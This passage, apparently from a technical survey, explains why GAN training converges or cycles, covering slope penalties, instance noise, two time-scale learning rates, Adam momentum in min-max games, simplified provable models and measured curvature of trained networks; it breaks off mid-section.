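The theorem requires a loss with curvature at zero, which excludes the Wasserstein GAN. It also requires a generator that can reproduce the data, although a variant drops this condition for discriminators that are linear in their weights. Q and P must have no flat directions, except along families of equivalent weights. The most restrictive condition is that every generator close to the equilibrium must produce samples on exactly the same set of points as the data.

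Distributions that cover the whole space meet the overlap condition. Image distributions probably do not, because the generator's samples and the data each lie on a thin surface, and a small change in the generator's weights moves its surface off the data's. Nagarajan and Kolter offer a weaker condition, which requires the equilibrium discriminators to output zero on samples from nearby generators too, but they concede that it is still strong. Heusel and colleagues called the theorem's assumptions unrealistic.

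The Dirac-GAN shows how damping can disappear without overlap. Its discriminator gives x the score ψx, which is zero at the data point x = 0 for every ψ, so Q is zero and there is no damping. Mescheder and colleagues point out that the same GAN converges locally, without a penalty, if the score is ψe^x. The score at the data point is then ψ, and the eigenvalues become about −0.25 ± 0.43i. For images, the undamped quantity is the discriminator's slope perpendicular to the image surface. A discriminator whose features happen to link that slope to the scores would be stable, but Mescheder and colleagues caution that such features may be hard to find in practice.

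### Damping from noise and slope penalties

Instance noise is independent Gaussian noise that one adds to every real and generated sample before the discriminator scores it. Researchers proposed it to make distributions overlap, so that their divergence would be well defined, but it also changes the dynamics. Suppose the generator in the Dirac-GAN is already perfect and the discriminator has a slope. Noise now scatters real and generated points on both sides of 0, and the slope gives them different scores for no good reason. The logarithmic loss punishes a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident success, so the discriminator does best by flattening its slope. With noise of standard deviation σ, the eigenvalues for the standard loss are

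−σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − 1/4)

Any amount of noise makes the real part of the eigenvalues negative. At σ² = 2 the square root is zero and the rotation disappears, so training near the equilibrium behaves like ordinary minimisation. For smaller σ², the learning rate must stay under 2σ², which is only 0.02 for σ = 0.1. The same formula applies if the data and the generated samples themselves have a spread of σ. Image data that technically fill the space but concentrate near a thin surface could therefore satisfy the overlap condition and still need an impractically small learning rate.

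A penalty on the discriminator's slope has a similar effect without the noise. Roth and colleagues had derived one as an approximation to instance noise, and Mescheder and colleagues simplified it. With s(x) for the raw score and ∇s(x) for its gradient with respect to the pixels, their two versions are

R1 = (γ/2)·E[‖∇s(x)‖²], averaged over real samples x

R2 = (γ/2)·E[‖∇s(G(z))‖²], averaged over generated samples

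The discriminator maximises V minus the penalty, and the generator's loss stays the same. These penalties are zero-centred, meaning that they are smallest when the slope is zero. WGAN-GP, a widely used version of the Wasserstein GAN, instead penalises slopes that differ from 1. At the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN the correct slope is zero, and Mescheder and colleagues proved that WGAN-GP with a fixed learning rate does not converge there.

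In the Dirac-GAN both R1 and R2 equal γψ²/2, which adds the term −γψ to the discriminator's update. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

For every positive γ the real parts are negative, and at γ = 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 for the standard loss, the rotation disappears.

Mescheder and colleagues extended this to general GANs in their Theorem 4.1. With R1 or R2, simultaneous and alternating gradient steps both converge to the family of equilibria at an exponential rate if training starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. The distributions no longer have to overlap. The penalty adds a term to Q that damps changes in the discriminator's slope at the data, including its slope perpendicular to the image surface.

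The other assumptions remain demanding:

- Some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the matching discriminator scores zero in a neighbourhood of the data.
- The loss has f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0, although a variant covers the Wasserstein loss.
- The equivalent equilibria form smooth surfaces, and the discriminator is strong enough to detect any small departure of the generator from the data distribution.

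The theorem also assumes exact averages rather than averages over batches from a finite dataset. Mescheder and colleagues left finite samples, and generators that cannot match the data, to future work. The paper introducing R3GAN, a later GAN, extended the result to a different loss.

Damping can also come from the generator's loss. Nagarajan and Kolter added a multiple of the squared length of the discriminator's gradient to this loss, which makes the zero block of the Jacobian nonzero and even the Wasserstein GAN locally stable. In a test on data with eight clusters, the generator quickly spread its samples over all of them, while ordinary GAN training is known to collapse on that task. Mescheder and co-authors had earlier proposed consensus optimisation, which penalises the gradients of both networks. They later warned that it can create new attractors that are not solutions of the game.

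### How the penalty limits the learning rate

The phrase "small enough learning rate" hides a tuning problem, which the penalised Dirac-GAN makes explicit. For the standard loss and γ below 1, a = γ/2 and a² + b² = 1/4, so the eigenvalue test for simultaneous steps gives

h < 4γ

With γ = 0.2, learning rates below 0.8 are locally stable. At h = 0.1 the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 0.991 per step in the long run, so it halves roughly every 79 steps. Without the penalty, the limit is zero and no positive learning rate works. Other combinations behave as follows:

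| Penalty γ | Learning rate h | Long-run factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.001 | spirals out |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.0002 | spirals out |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.991 | converges |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.980 | converges |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.025 | spirals out |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.950 | converges |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.997 | converges slowly |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.99 | diverges |

A penalty that is too weak for the learning rate does not stop the outward drift. A penalty that is too strong keeps the discriminator so flat that it gives the generator little direction, and it also makes the discriminator overshoot when steps are large. Someone who tries a penalty of 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.1 might conclude that penalties do not work, although training would have converged at a learning rate of 0.05.

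Alternating updates allow larger learning rates in this game. If the generator moves first, the outward drift cancels as it did without the penalty, and the condition becomes h² + 8γh < 16. For γ = 0.2 the limit is about 3.3, roughly four times the limit for simultaneous updates. These numbers do not apply to image GANs, whose eigenvalues depend on the data and the architecture. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that some safe learning rate exists, but calculating it requires the Jacobian at an equilibrium that training has not yet found.

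### Tests of R1 and R2

Mescheder and colleagues began with two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution directly. They compared unregularised training, R1, R2 and WGAN-GP (with one or five critic updates) on four distributions and six small architectures. Each run lasted 50,000 iterations, and they reported the best setting for each method. R1 and R2 performed similarly, and slightly better than the rest.

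The comparison gave the penalised methods an advantage. It tested every method with two optimisers and four learning rates per optimiser, but it also tested the penalised methods with three penalty strengths. Their best results therefore came from 24 settings, compared with 8 for unregularised training. A slight lead may partly reflect the larger search.

The shape of the learned discriminators is more informative. On data arranged in a circle, R1 and R2 produced discriminators that were flat and close to zero around the data, as the theorem predicts. Unregularised training and WGAN-GP also settled, but at what Mescheder and colleagues call energy solutions, where the discriminator is flat on the data and its scores get worse in every direction away from them. This pushes stray generated samples back towards the data. The Dirac-GAN also has such solutions if its discriminator may include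 a term in x². Unpenalised GANs with flexible discriminators may therefore converge for a reason that the two-parameter Dirac-GAN rules out by construction.

The image experiments showed larger differences. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional GAN and γ = 10, training was stable with R1 and R2 and unstable without a penalty. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes at 128 × 128 pixels, unregularised training quickly collapsed, while training with R1 ran for 500,000 iterations. The model trained with R1 had an Inception Score of 30.2. This score is higher when a classifier labels individual images confidently and the set of images covers many classes. A generator of 1024 × 1024 faces was also trained with R1 in about 300,000 iterations, without the usual technique of starting at low resolution and adding layers.

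These results support the penalty as a practical tool, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. The runs began from random weights rather than near an equilibrium, and Mescheder and colleagues measured sample quality, not whether the weights had settled. They sampled from a running average of the generator's weights, which improved the results slightly, so the latest weights were probably still moving. WGAN-GP also did well on CIFAR-10 despite failing on the Dirac-GAN. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may circle so close to the equilibrium that the images are good anyway, or may have found an energy solution.

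### Separate learning rates for the two networks

Heusel and colleagues' two time-scale update rule instead gives each network its own learning rate. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay close to its best response, as the 2014 proof requires, without being trained to completion between generator steps.

"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." (2017) applies a 1997 result by Borkar to prove a theorem about training with learning rates that shrink over time. Both rates must shrink slowly enough that each has an infinite sum over all steps, but fast enough to average out the noise from small batches, and the ratio of the generator's rate to the discriminator's must go to zero. For example, the discriminator's rate at step n could be n^(−0.6) and the generator's n^(−0.9). After a million steps, the generator's rate would be about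 1/63 of the discriminator's. The theorem also requires smooth gradients and weights that stay bounded. The smoothness requirement excludes networks with the common ReLU activation. Under these conditions, training converges with probability one to a local Nash equilibrium.

Most of the difficulty is in one further assumption. For any fixed generator near the solution, the discriminator must converge to a best response that varies smoothly with the generator's weights, and the generator must converge when it faces that best response. The theorem combines these two kinds of convergence into joint convergence of the two networks.

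Mescheder and colleagues object that the Dirac-GAN violates this assumption. Unless the generator already matches the data, a steeper discriminator is always better, so no best response exists. In their simulations of the Dirac-GAN, training with two time scales showed no sign of converging. They add that Wasserstein GANs usually violate the assumption too, because the best critic can jump as the generator passes the data. Two time scales might still help there, they say.

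For cases like this, Heusel and colleagues had suggested adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay on the discriminator is γψ²/2, the same term as R1. It gives the discriminator a unique best response that changes smoothly with θ, so the assumption holds. The results in the two papers therefore agree that convergence in this example requires extra damping, which separate learning rates do not supply.

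Heusel and colleagues illustrated their rule on the function (1 + x²)(100 − y²), which one player lowers through x and the other raises through y. Learning rates of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y gave faster convergence than equal rates. At the solution, the function is 100 times as steeply curved in x as in y, and the unequal rates compensate for that. The game has no rotation there, so the example shows only that separate rates help when the two players have different curvature, which is a more modest benefit than preventing cycles.

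On images, Heusel and colleagues trained each configuration eight times with Adam, at constant learning rates that they tuned for each experiment. The best FIDs were:

| Model and data | One rate | Two rates | Discriminator's rate relative to generator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 1/5 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 70.4 | 57.5 | 1/10 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 24.8 | 3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 20.5 | 9.5 | 3 |

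Two rates gave a lower FID in every case, and the runs varied less. With DCGAN, however, the generator had the higher rate, the reverse of what the theorem prescribes. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not directly determine how much one network disturbs the other. That is reasonable, but it means practitioners cannot use the theorem to decide which network should have the higher rate. The WGAN-GP comparison also changed two things at once, since the two-rate version updated the critic once per generator step instead of five times. The experiments show that a second learning rate is worth tuning, but not whether the theorem explains why.

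### How little curvature is enough

The penalised Dirac-GAN converges even though only the discriminator is damped. A 2024 theorem by G. Wang and L. Chizat shows that this is typical. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026) summarises the theorem as the surprising fact that partial curvature is generically enough for gradient descent-ascent to converge locally.

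To see why, we can split the Jacobian into S + A, where the symmetric part S contains each player's own curvature and the antisymmetric part A contains their interaction. A only rotates the displacement from the equilibrium, so all shrinking comes from S. If S damps only one direction out of thousands, a displacement in another direction does not shrink at first, but A normally rotates it into the damped direction eventually. The displacement can avoid damping only if A has an eigenvector that lies entirely in the undamped directions. For a fixed nonzero S and an A drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of such an eigenvector is zero, which is what "generically" means here.

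In the game x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ − y₁²/2, one player changes the x's to lower the value, and the other changes the y's to raise it. The term −y₁²/2 damps x₁ and y₁, but nothing connects them to x₂ and y₂, which circle forever. Adding a weak link, 0.1·x₁y₂, makes all four variables converge.

But the system converges very slowly. The weakest eigenvalue has a real part of only about −0.0004 and an imaginary part close to 2. Simultaneous steps therefore need a learning rate below about 0.0002 to converge, and even at the best rate the distance to the equilibrium takes nearly 40 million steps to halve. Partial curvature seems to make perpetual cycling exceptional in continuous time, and it may be one reason GANs are more stable than the Dirac-GAN suggests. But a run of a few hundred thousand steps can still look like cycling. The theorem also does not establish convergence for the Dirac-GAN itself, where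 S is zero.

### Momentum and Adam

In ordinary minimisation, momentum speeds up training and usually permits larger steps, but rotation reverses its effect. When two players circle an equilibrium, the current gradient points along the circle, while a gradient from several steps ago points slightly outward from the current position. Positive momentum adds these old gradients and so pushes the players away from the equilibrium, whereas negative momentum subtracts them and pulls the players inward. Gidel and colleagues reported in 2019 that negative momentum often made GAN training more stable, and Feng and colleagues set out to explain this for Adam.

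Adam adds a small constant ε to v, its running average of squared gradients, to avoid dividing by zero. At an equilibrium the gradients vanish, so only ε remains in the denominator, and Adam reduces to gradient descent with momentum and a step size of h/√ε. Feng and colleagues derived the exact limit on the learning rate for simultaneous updates. With an eigenvalue −a + bi of the plain gradient dynamics, it is

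h/√ε < 2a(1 − β1²) / [(1 + β1²)(a² + b²) + 2β1(b² − a²)]

When rotation dominates, b is larger than a, and raising β1 over most of its range lowers the largest stable value of h/√ε. For the Dirac-GAN with γ = 0.2, this limit is 0.8 without momentum, 0.28 at β1 = 0.5 and 0.04 at β1 = 0.9, but 1.8 at β1 = −0.5. In minimisation, b is zero, and the same formula gives a limit that increases with β1.

For bilinear games such as xy, a and the limit are both zero. Feng and colleagues conclude that Adam diverges on these games whatever its settings. This does not conflict with Heusel and colleagues' earlier argument that their two time-scale convergence theorem extends to Adam. The theorem assumes that a player facing a fixed opponent has a stable best response to converge to, and in a bilinear game there is none.

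The local formula does not contain β2, and it applies only where gradients are small compared with √ε. Feng and colleagues note that gradients in practice are much larger than the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. They therefore added an analysis of training away from the equilibrium. Because Adam takes finite steps, it follows a slightly different path from the continuous dynamics, as if each player had an extra term in its objective. When interaction dominates, the main effect of that term is that each player tends to increase the other's gradients, in proportion to

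K = (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) − (1 + β2)/(1 − β2)

A small β1 and a large β2 make K low, which should steer training toward regions with small gradients. In minimisation, where the extra term acts on the player's own gradients, earlier work found that a large β1 and a small β2 have this effect.

Feng and colleagues tested the prediction on GANs with the WGAN-GP setup, using two architectures and two image sets. All runs had a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 64. With β2 at 0.9, the Inception Scores were:

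| Model and data | β1 = 0.5 | β1 = 0 | β1 = −0.3 | β1 = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.16 | 7.02 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| ResNet, STL-10 | 4.45 | 6.45 | 7.18 | 6.88 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 4.94 | 6.80 | 7.01 | 6.76 |
| CNN, STL-10 | 6.78 | 7.59 | 7.79 | 7.52 |

Most of the gain comes from removing positive momentum. Lowering momentum from 0 to −0.3 clearly helps only the ResNet on STL-10, since the other differences are within the reported spread of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Lowering β2 from 0.9 to 0.3 with β1 fixed reduced the scores from 7.19 to 5.57 for the ResNet on STL-10 and from 7.01 to 6.28 for the CNN on CIFAR-10. Runs with smaller average gradients tended to have better scores. A self-attention GAN tested on CelebA faces showed the same trends in FID.

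The direction of these effects fits the theory, but their size does not. Raising β1 from 0 to 0.5 changes K only from −18 to −16, yet it worsened the ResNet's score on CIFAR-10 by almost three points. Lowering β2 from 0.9 to 0.3 raises K to about −1 but worsened the same model's score by less than one point. Something else must cause much of the harm from momentum, plausibly the stricter limit on the learning rate. Every run used the same learning rate, so the experiments do not show how well β1 = 0.5 would do with a smaller one, but they do show that the usual defaults from minimisation are a poor starting point for a GAN.

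### Getting close enough to converge

All of these theorems guarantee convergence only once training is close enough to an equilibrium, and they do not show that it will get there. They do not give the size of the neighbourhood in which the guarantee holds, and a randomly initialised network is presumably far outside it. Nagarajan and Kolter call this perhaps the most notable limitation of their analysis and suggest that a local result may be all that is possible for general networks. The theorems also do not prove that a suitable equilibrium exists. Farnia and Ozdaglar construct games that have none, and Theorem 4.1 does not apply to a real generator if it cannot quite reproduce the data.

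Even a stable equilibrium may be unreachable from some starting points. The solution that Hsieh and colleagues found inside an unstable cycle passes the eigenvalue test, but a run that starts outside the cycle would not reach it even with a smaller learning rate. A proof that training succeeds from an ordinary starting point has to cover the whole path, and so far researchers have managed this only for generators and discriminators much simpler than those used in practice.

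## Convergence proofs for simplified GANs

Researchers have proved that training succeeds from an ordinary starting point by simplifying the networks, the data or the updates enough to analyze the whole course of training. Other simplified models don't guarantee success but give exact formulas for how the hyperparameters affect training. How far these results apply to real GANs depends on which difficulties the simplification removed.

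### Hidden convexity

In some games, the objective is convex for the player minimizing it and concave for the player maximizing it. If the curvature for both players stays above some positive minimum, gradient descent-ascent with small enough steps converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. Games between neural networks rarely have this convex-concave structure in the weights, but some have it in the networks' outputs, a property called hidden convexity.

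Suppose one player outputs a number A to lower ½A² + AB − ½B², and the other outputs B to raise it. This game is easy in terms of A and B, and its only equilibrium is A = B = 0. Now suppose the first player controls A only through a weight θ, with A = θ² − 1. When B is 0, the objective is ½(θ² − 1)², which has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a local maximum at θ = 0. At θ = 0, a small change in θ has no first-order effect on A, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero and A stays at −1 during training.

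Hidden convexity therefore helps only while the weights can move the outputs in every direction. The smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, σ_min, measures this. It is zero when small weight changes cannot produce some change in the outputs. With the opponent held fixed, and μ for the curvature in the outputs, hidden convexity gives

‖gradient‖² ≥ 2μσ_min² · (distance of the objective from its best value)

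As long as σ_min stays above zero, a player's gradient can vanish only at a best response, so there are no false stopping points.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, used this inequality to prove convergence from random weights for two networks with one hidden layer each. A wide network with random Gaussian weights very probably starts with σ_min well above zero, and σ_min stays there as long as the weights remain within some distance of their starting values. The proof bounds how far the weights move by tracking a weighted sum of what each player could still gain, which shrinks by a fixed factor per round. The steps shrink with it, so their total length is finite, and in wide enough networks it is less than that distance. Training then converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium. The updates must alternate, because simultaneous ones can diverge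 even in games with hidden convexity.

The required width grows roughly as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the input dimension. For CIFAR-10's training set, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, that is about 40 billion hidden units, even if all constants are 1. Comparable results for minimising a single loss need a width that grows only in proportion to n. The random initial weights must also be small, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that training then starts "mildly close" to equilibrium. The theorem is therefore closer to the local ones than it first appears, because the extreme width puts a random start within reach of an equilibrium.

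GANs are one of the paper's motivating applications, but its theorem does not cover the standard GAN. The theorem requires each player to have a strongly convex cost on its own outputs, and the two sets of outputs to interact bilinearly, as in the term AB. It also assumes that both networks receive fixed inputs, whereas a GAN's discriminator receives the generator's output. If the generator outputs c and the discriminator gives x the score wx², the interaction is wc², which is convex in c when w is positive and concave when w is negative. The Dirac-GAN with a Wasserstein loss has a bilinear interaction, ψθ, only because its critic is linear, and its generator still lacks the cost that the theorem requires. The theorem makes it plausible that width and random initialisation help in games between networks, but it does not explain why GANs converge, and the paper has no experiments.

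### A GAN that stochastic gradients can train

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of SGD in GANs* (Kontonis, Liu and Tzamos, 2020) keeps the original GAN game but simplifies the data. The generator multiplies Gaussian noise by a d × d matrix and applies a known function such as ReLU, and the data come from a network of the same form. Training only has to find a matrix that reproduces the data distribution.

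The discriminator is designed for this problem. It inverts the known function wherever possible, computes a quadratic score from the result, and outputs 1/2 for all other samples. With the generator fixed, the objective is then strongly concave in the discriminator's parameters, so stochastic gradient steps bring the discriminator close to its optimum. The algorithm restarts the discriminator from random values before every generator step and trains it almost to completion. With 99% probability, the generator ends within a chosen total variation distance ε of the data distribution, so the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most ε. Few GAN theorems establish this kind of distribution matching for gradient training.

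Training needs about d²/ε² samples, which is close to the theoretical minimum, but many more updates. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 10,000 samples and a million generator steps, each preceded by 10,000 discriminator steps. Kontonis and colleagues cite a similar linear GAN, in which ordinary descent-ascent diverges, as strong evidence that GANs need such nested training. That conclusion seems too broad, because GANs often produce good images with one discriminator step per generator step, and a slope penalty can make such training converge locally.

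In *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2017) proved convergence for an arbitrary generator and a single-layer discriminator. With this restriction, the objective is concave for the discriminator, and their method approaches an equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. In this mixed equilibrium, each player picks at random from its networks of all past rounds, so the final model is a collection of generators. The theorem also assumes that the generator finds the exact minimum of its accumulated loss in every round, which is itself a hard problem for a deep network.

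### Kernel discriminators and mode collapse

Unlike the Dirac-GAN, models with several separate data points can represent mode collapse. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) replaces the generator network with freely moving points, each carrying a fixed share of the probability. At every update, the discriminator raises its score in a bump around each real point, lowers it in a bump around each generated point, and shrinks the whole score slightly. The generated points then move in the direction that increases their score. The kernel width σ sets the size of the bumps, and the regularisation strength λ sets how fast old scores fade.

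The analysis assumes that the real points are so far apart, compared with σ, that a generated point feels at most one of them. What happens near a real point then depends on how much probability is there:

- If the real point has more probability than the generated points around it, they converge to it from nearby starts, provided the steps are small.
- If the generated points together have more, the real point repels them. Exact mode collapse, with several generated points resting on one real point, is therefore unstable when all points have equal probability.
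- The repelled points can still get stuck at a distance proportional to σ. Becker and colleagues call this approximate mode collapse.

In one dimension, for example, suppose two generated points are drawn to the same real point, and all three have equal probability. If the discriminator adapts much faster than the generator, the generated points settle 0.68σ on either side of the real one. Another real point then has no generated point near it, and the high discriminator scores around it are too far away to attract one. A generated point far from all the data can also drift away in a straight line, because the discriminator gives low scores to the places it has just been, and it keeps moving away from them.

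Wider kernels prevent both failures but distinguish nearby points poorly, so convergence close to the data is slow. Becker and colleagues simulated four points on a circle and ten on a sphere in ten dimensions, with 100 trials at each kernel width. With very narrow kernels, the generated points could end up farther from the data than they started. With very wide kernels, training was slow and oscillated. Intermediate widths worked best.

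Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, then calculated the exact eigenvalues near a real point for equally weighted generated points. When the real point has more probability than the generated points near it, two conditions on the learning rates are enough for stability:

discriminator's rate < 2/λ and generator's rate < λσ²

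Halving the kernel width cuts the guaranteed safe learning rate for the generator to a quarter. λ has the same role as the penalty γ in the Dirac-GAN: more regularisation allows a faster generator but requires a slower discriminator.

The same formulas show that, with small learning rates, narrowing the kernel speeds up convergence only until the fading of old scores limits the speed. For a real point of probability 1, a generated point of probability 0.8, equal learning rates and λ = 1, this happens at σ = 0.4. Someone who tried only kernel widths below that value would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that kernel width never matters. In simulations with small learning rates, one generated point converged at almost exactly the predicted speed.

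The argument for using this model is that very wide neural networks train approximately like kernel methods. But practitioners cannot directly set a kernel width for a neural discriminator, and a real generator cannot move each sample independently. The formulas are therefore more useful as evidence that the settings interact than as a source of values.

### A solvable model in high dimensions

*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) analyzes a GAN whose two networks are simple enough to predict the course of noisy training. Each real sample combines a few hidden features with random noise in a space of very high dimension n. A linear generator is trained to learn the directions of the features, and the discriminator's score is quadratic. Individual weights move randomly, but the overlaps between the real directions and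 those learned by the two networks follow a fixed set of differential equations, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

Let τ be the discriminator's learning rate, τ′ the generator's, η the variance of the noise, and λ the strength of a feature, meaning its average squared size. If the generator's own random inputs have the right strengths, training can escape total failure and perfect recovery is locally stable for features in the range

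τη² < λ < 2τ²η²/τ′

With η = 1, for example:

| Discriminator's rate τ | Generator's rate τ′ | Feature strengths in range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 to 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 to 8 |

Features below the range are too weak to recover from the noise, and features above it make perfect recovery unstable. The upper limit is 2τ/τ′ times the lower one, so data with both strong and weak features need a discriminator that learns much faster than the generator. Heusel and colleagues' two time-scale theorem also has the discriminator learn faster, but the rates that worked best for their DCGANs did not follow this pattern. Without noise the range disappears, much as the Dirac-GAN fails to converge without instance noise or a penalty.

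Correlated features can be learned together even when each is too weak to be learned alone. At τ = 0.1 and η = 1, two features of strength 0.08 are both below the threshold, but if their average product is 0.05, their shared direction has strength 0.13. Stability also depends on the generator's inputs. With τ = 0.1, τ′ = 0.01 and a real feature of strength 1, perfect recovery is unstable, whatever the starting weights, if the generator gives that feature a strength below about 0.89.

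Simulations with n = 1,500 closely followed the equations. On MNIST, estimating strengths separately for each digit class brought the learned directions somewhat closer to those of held-out images than using equal strengths with the same total (a distance of 0.90 rather than 1.03). Bond and Doğan present these mechanisms as hypotheses for deeper GANs. Their stability results are local and do not cover Adam or nonlinear networks.

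### Bad basins in the loss

In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) analyzed the generator's loss when the discriminator is always optimal, rather than following a training run. They started from n distinct real points and let the generator place n points anywhere. The loss is not convex in the positions of these generated points, although the 2014 proof had found it convex in the generator's density.

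The original GAN loss is separable, which means that it scores real and generated samples separately and adds the results. The alternative pairs each generated sample with a real one and depends only on the difference between their scores. For two real points and an unrestricted discriminator, the average losses are:

| Positions of the two generated points | Original loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
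| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, the other on neither | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Suppose both generated points are on the same real point. To cover the other real point, one of them must move away from the first, which raises the original loss from −0.48 to −0.35 before it can fall to −0.69. A generator that only takes steps that lower the loss therefore stays collapsed. The paired loss stays at −0.35 while the point moves and drops when it arrives.

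For n points, Sun and colleagues proved that a separable loss has nⁿ − n! such bad minima, one for every way of placing the generated points on real points that leaves at least one real point uncovered. That is 2 for two points and almost 10 billion for ten. The paired loss has none, because a continuous path leads from any arrangement to the solution without raising the loss. The results extend to the weights of sufficiently powerful networks. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, the paper that introduced R3GAN, attributes the difference to the decision boundary.

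According to this 2025 paper, when a single boundary separates all real samples from all generated ones, a separable loss encourages the generator to move its samples just past that boundary, regardless of where they land. A paired loss instead compares each generated sample with a real one.

A good landscape does not ensure that gradient steps reach the solution, and Sun and colleagues caution that an algorithm may not follow a path even when one exists. In the table, the loss changes only when points coincide exactly, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. In real training, the direction comes from the smoothness of a neural discriminator, which the landscape theorem leaves out.

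The landscape analysis also assumes an optimal discriminator, whereas in practice both networks change during training. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator always gives the real point a score of 0, so the paired loss equals the original loss up to a constant, and the parameters of the two networks circle exactly as before. Pairing can remove bad basins without removing any of this rotation, so a GAN with a paired loss may still need a penalty or other damping.

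Training can still succeed on a bad landscape. Sun and colleagues list good initial weights, long training, wide networks and enough hyperparameter tuning as ways to avoid or escape the basins. In their toy run with two clusters, the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.48, the value predicted for collapse, for a time before training escaped. Training with the paired loss escaped about three times as fast. Tuning may therefore help some GANs avoid or escape bad solutions that remain in the loss.

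### What a limited discriminator can miss

A training run can reach an equilibrium without learning the data distribution. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) considered a discriminator with p parameters and a generator that only replays a random sample of real examples. If the sample contains about p/ε² examples, up to constants and logarithms, no discriminator of that size can distinguish the generator from the full distribution by more than ε. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, about 100 million images would be enough, even if the real distribution contains far more. Giving the discriminator more training data does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

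The same limit makes an approximate equilibrium possible. Arora and colleagues proved that, against a mixture of about p/ε² generators, no discriminator of size p can do much better than answering 1/2 for every sample. Each generator in the mixture may produce practically a single image, so the equilibrium can amount to a list of stored examples. A single network can imitate the mixture, but in their construction it needs about p²/ε² parameters, or 100 trillion in the example above. This result is consistent with Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples of games without an equilibrium, because the generators in those games are more restricted.

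The result offers one explanation for how GANs can produce realistic samples without matching the data distribution. Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision resembles a network of moderate size, then samples that such networks cannot distinguish from real data will also look real to people, even when much of the data's variety is missing. They also stress that backpropagation may not easily find an equilibrium even when one exists.

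## Measurements of where trained GANs end up

In the networks measured so far, the weights of a good GAN tend to lie near a point that is stable while both networks train. This point is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because further training would move the generator away from it if the discriminator stopped training.

### What to measure

The simplest test for equilibrium is the joint gradient norm, the combined length of both networks' gradients. It should be close to zero near an equilibrium. It has to include both networks because one can have almost no gradient while the other is still changing.

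Curvature shows what kind of point the weights are near. Each network has a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to its own weights. If all the eigenvalues are positive at a point with zero gradient, no small move by that network alone lowers its loss. One clearly negative eigenvalue means such a move exists, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. The Jacobian of the training dynamics covers both networks together. Training is locally stable if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts, and large imaginary parts mean strong rotation.

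For ordinary networks, researchers plot the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that a GAN's two losses may be uninformative along such a line. They instead plotted the path-angle, the cosine of the angle between the line and the joint gradient. If the gradients only pull the weights toward the final point, the cosine switches sign there. If the weights only circle the point, the gradients are perpendicular to the line and the cosine is near zero, except for a bump close to the end. A mixture of attraction and rotation produces both the sign switch and the bump.

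### A stable point that is not a Nash equilibrium

Berard and colleagues constructed a small game to show how a point can be stable without being a Nash equilibrium. The generator has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and the discriminator has one, φ. Each player lowers its own loss:

generator's loss = (θ₂ − φθ₁ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ + φθ₂ − 1)²

discriminator's loss = φ(5θ₁ + 4θ₂ − 9)

Both gradients are zero at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and φ = 0. If φ stays at 0, the generator's loss is (θ₂ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ − 1)², so moving θ₁ away from 1 in either direction lowers this loss. The point is therefore a saddle of the generator's loss and not a Nash equilibrium.

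But when the discriminator trains too, φ moves away from 0. If θ₁ rises above 1, the discriminator lowers φ, which changes the generator's gradient so that it pushes θ₁ back down. The eigenvalues of the joint dynamics are about −0.18 and −0.41 ± 3.27i, so training converges from nearby starting points, and simultaneous steps are stable for learning rates below about 0.075. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but stays near the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough.

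### Curvature in trained networks

To find out whether real GANs behave this way, Berard and colleagues trained them with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP on three datasets:

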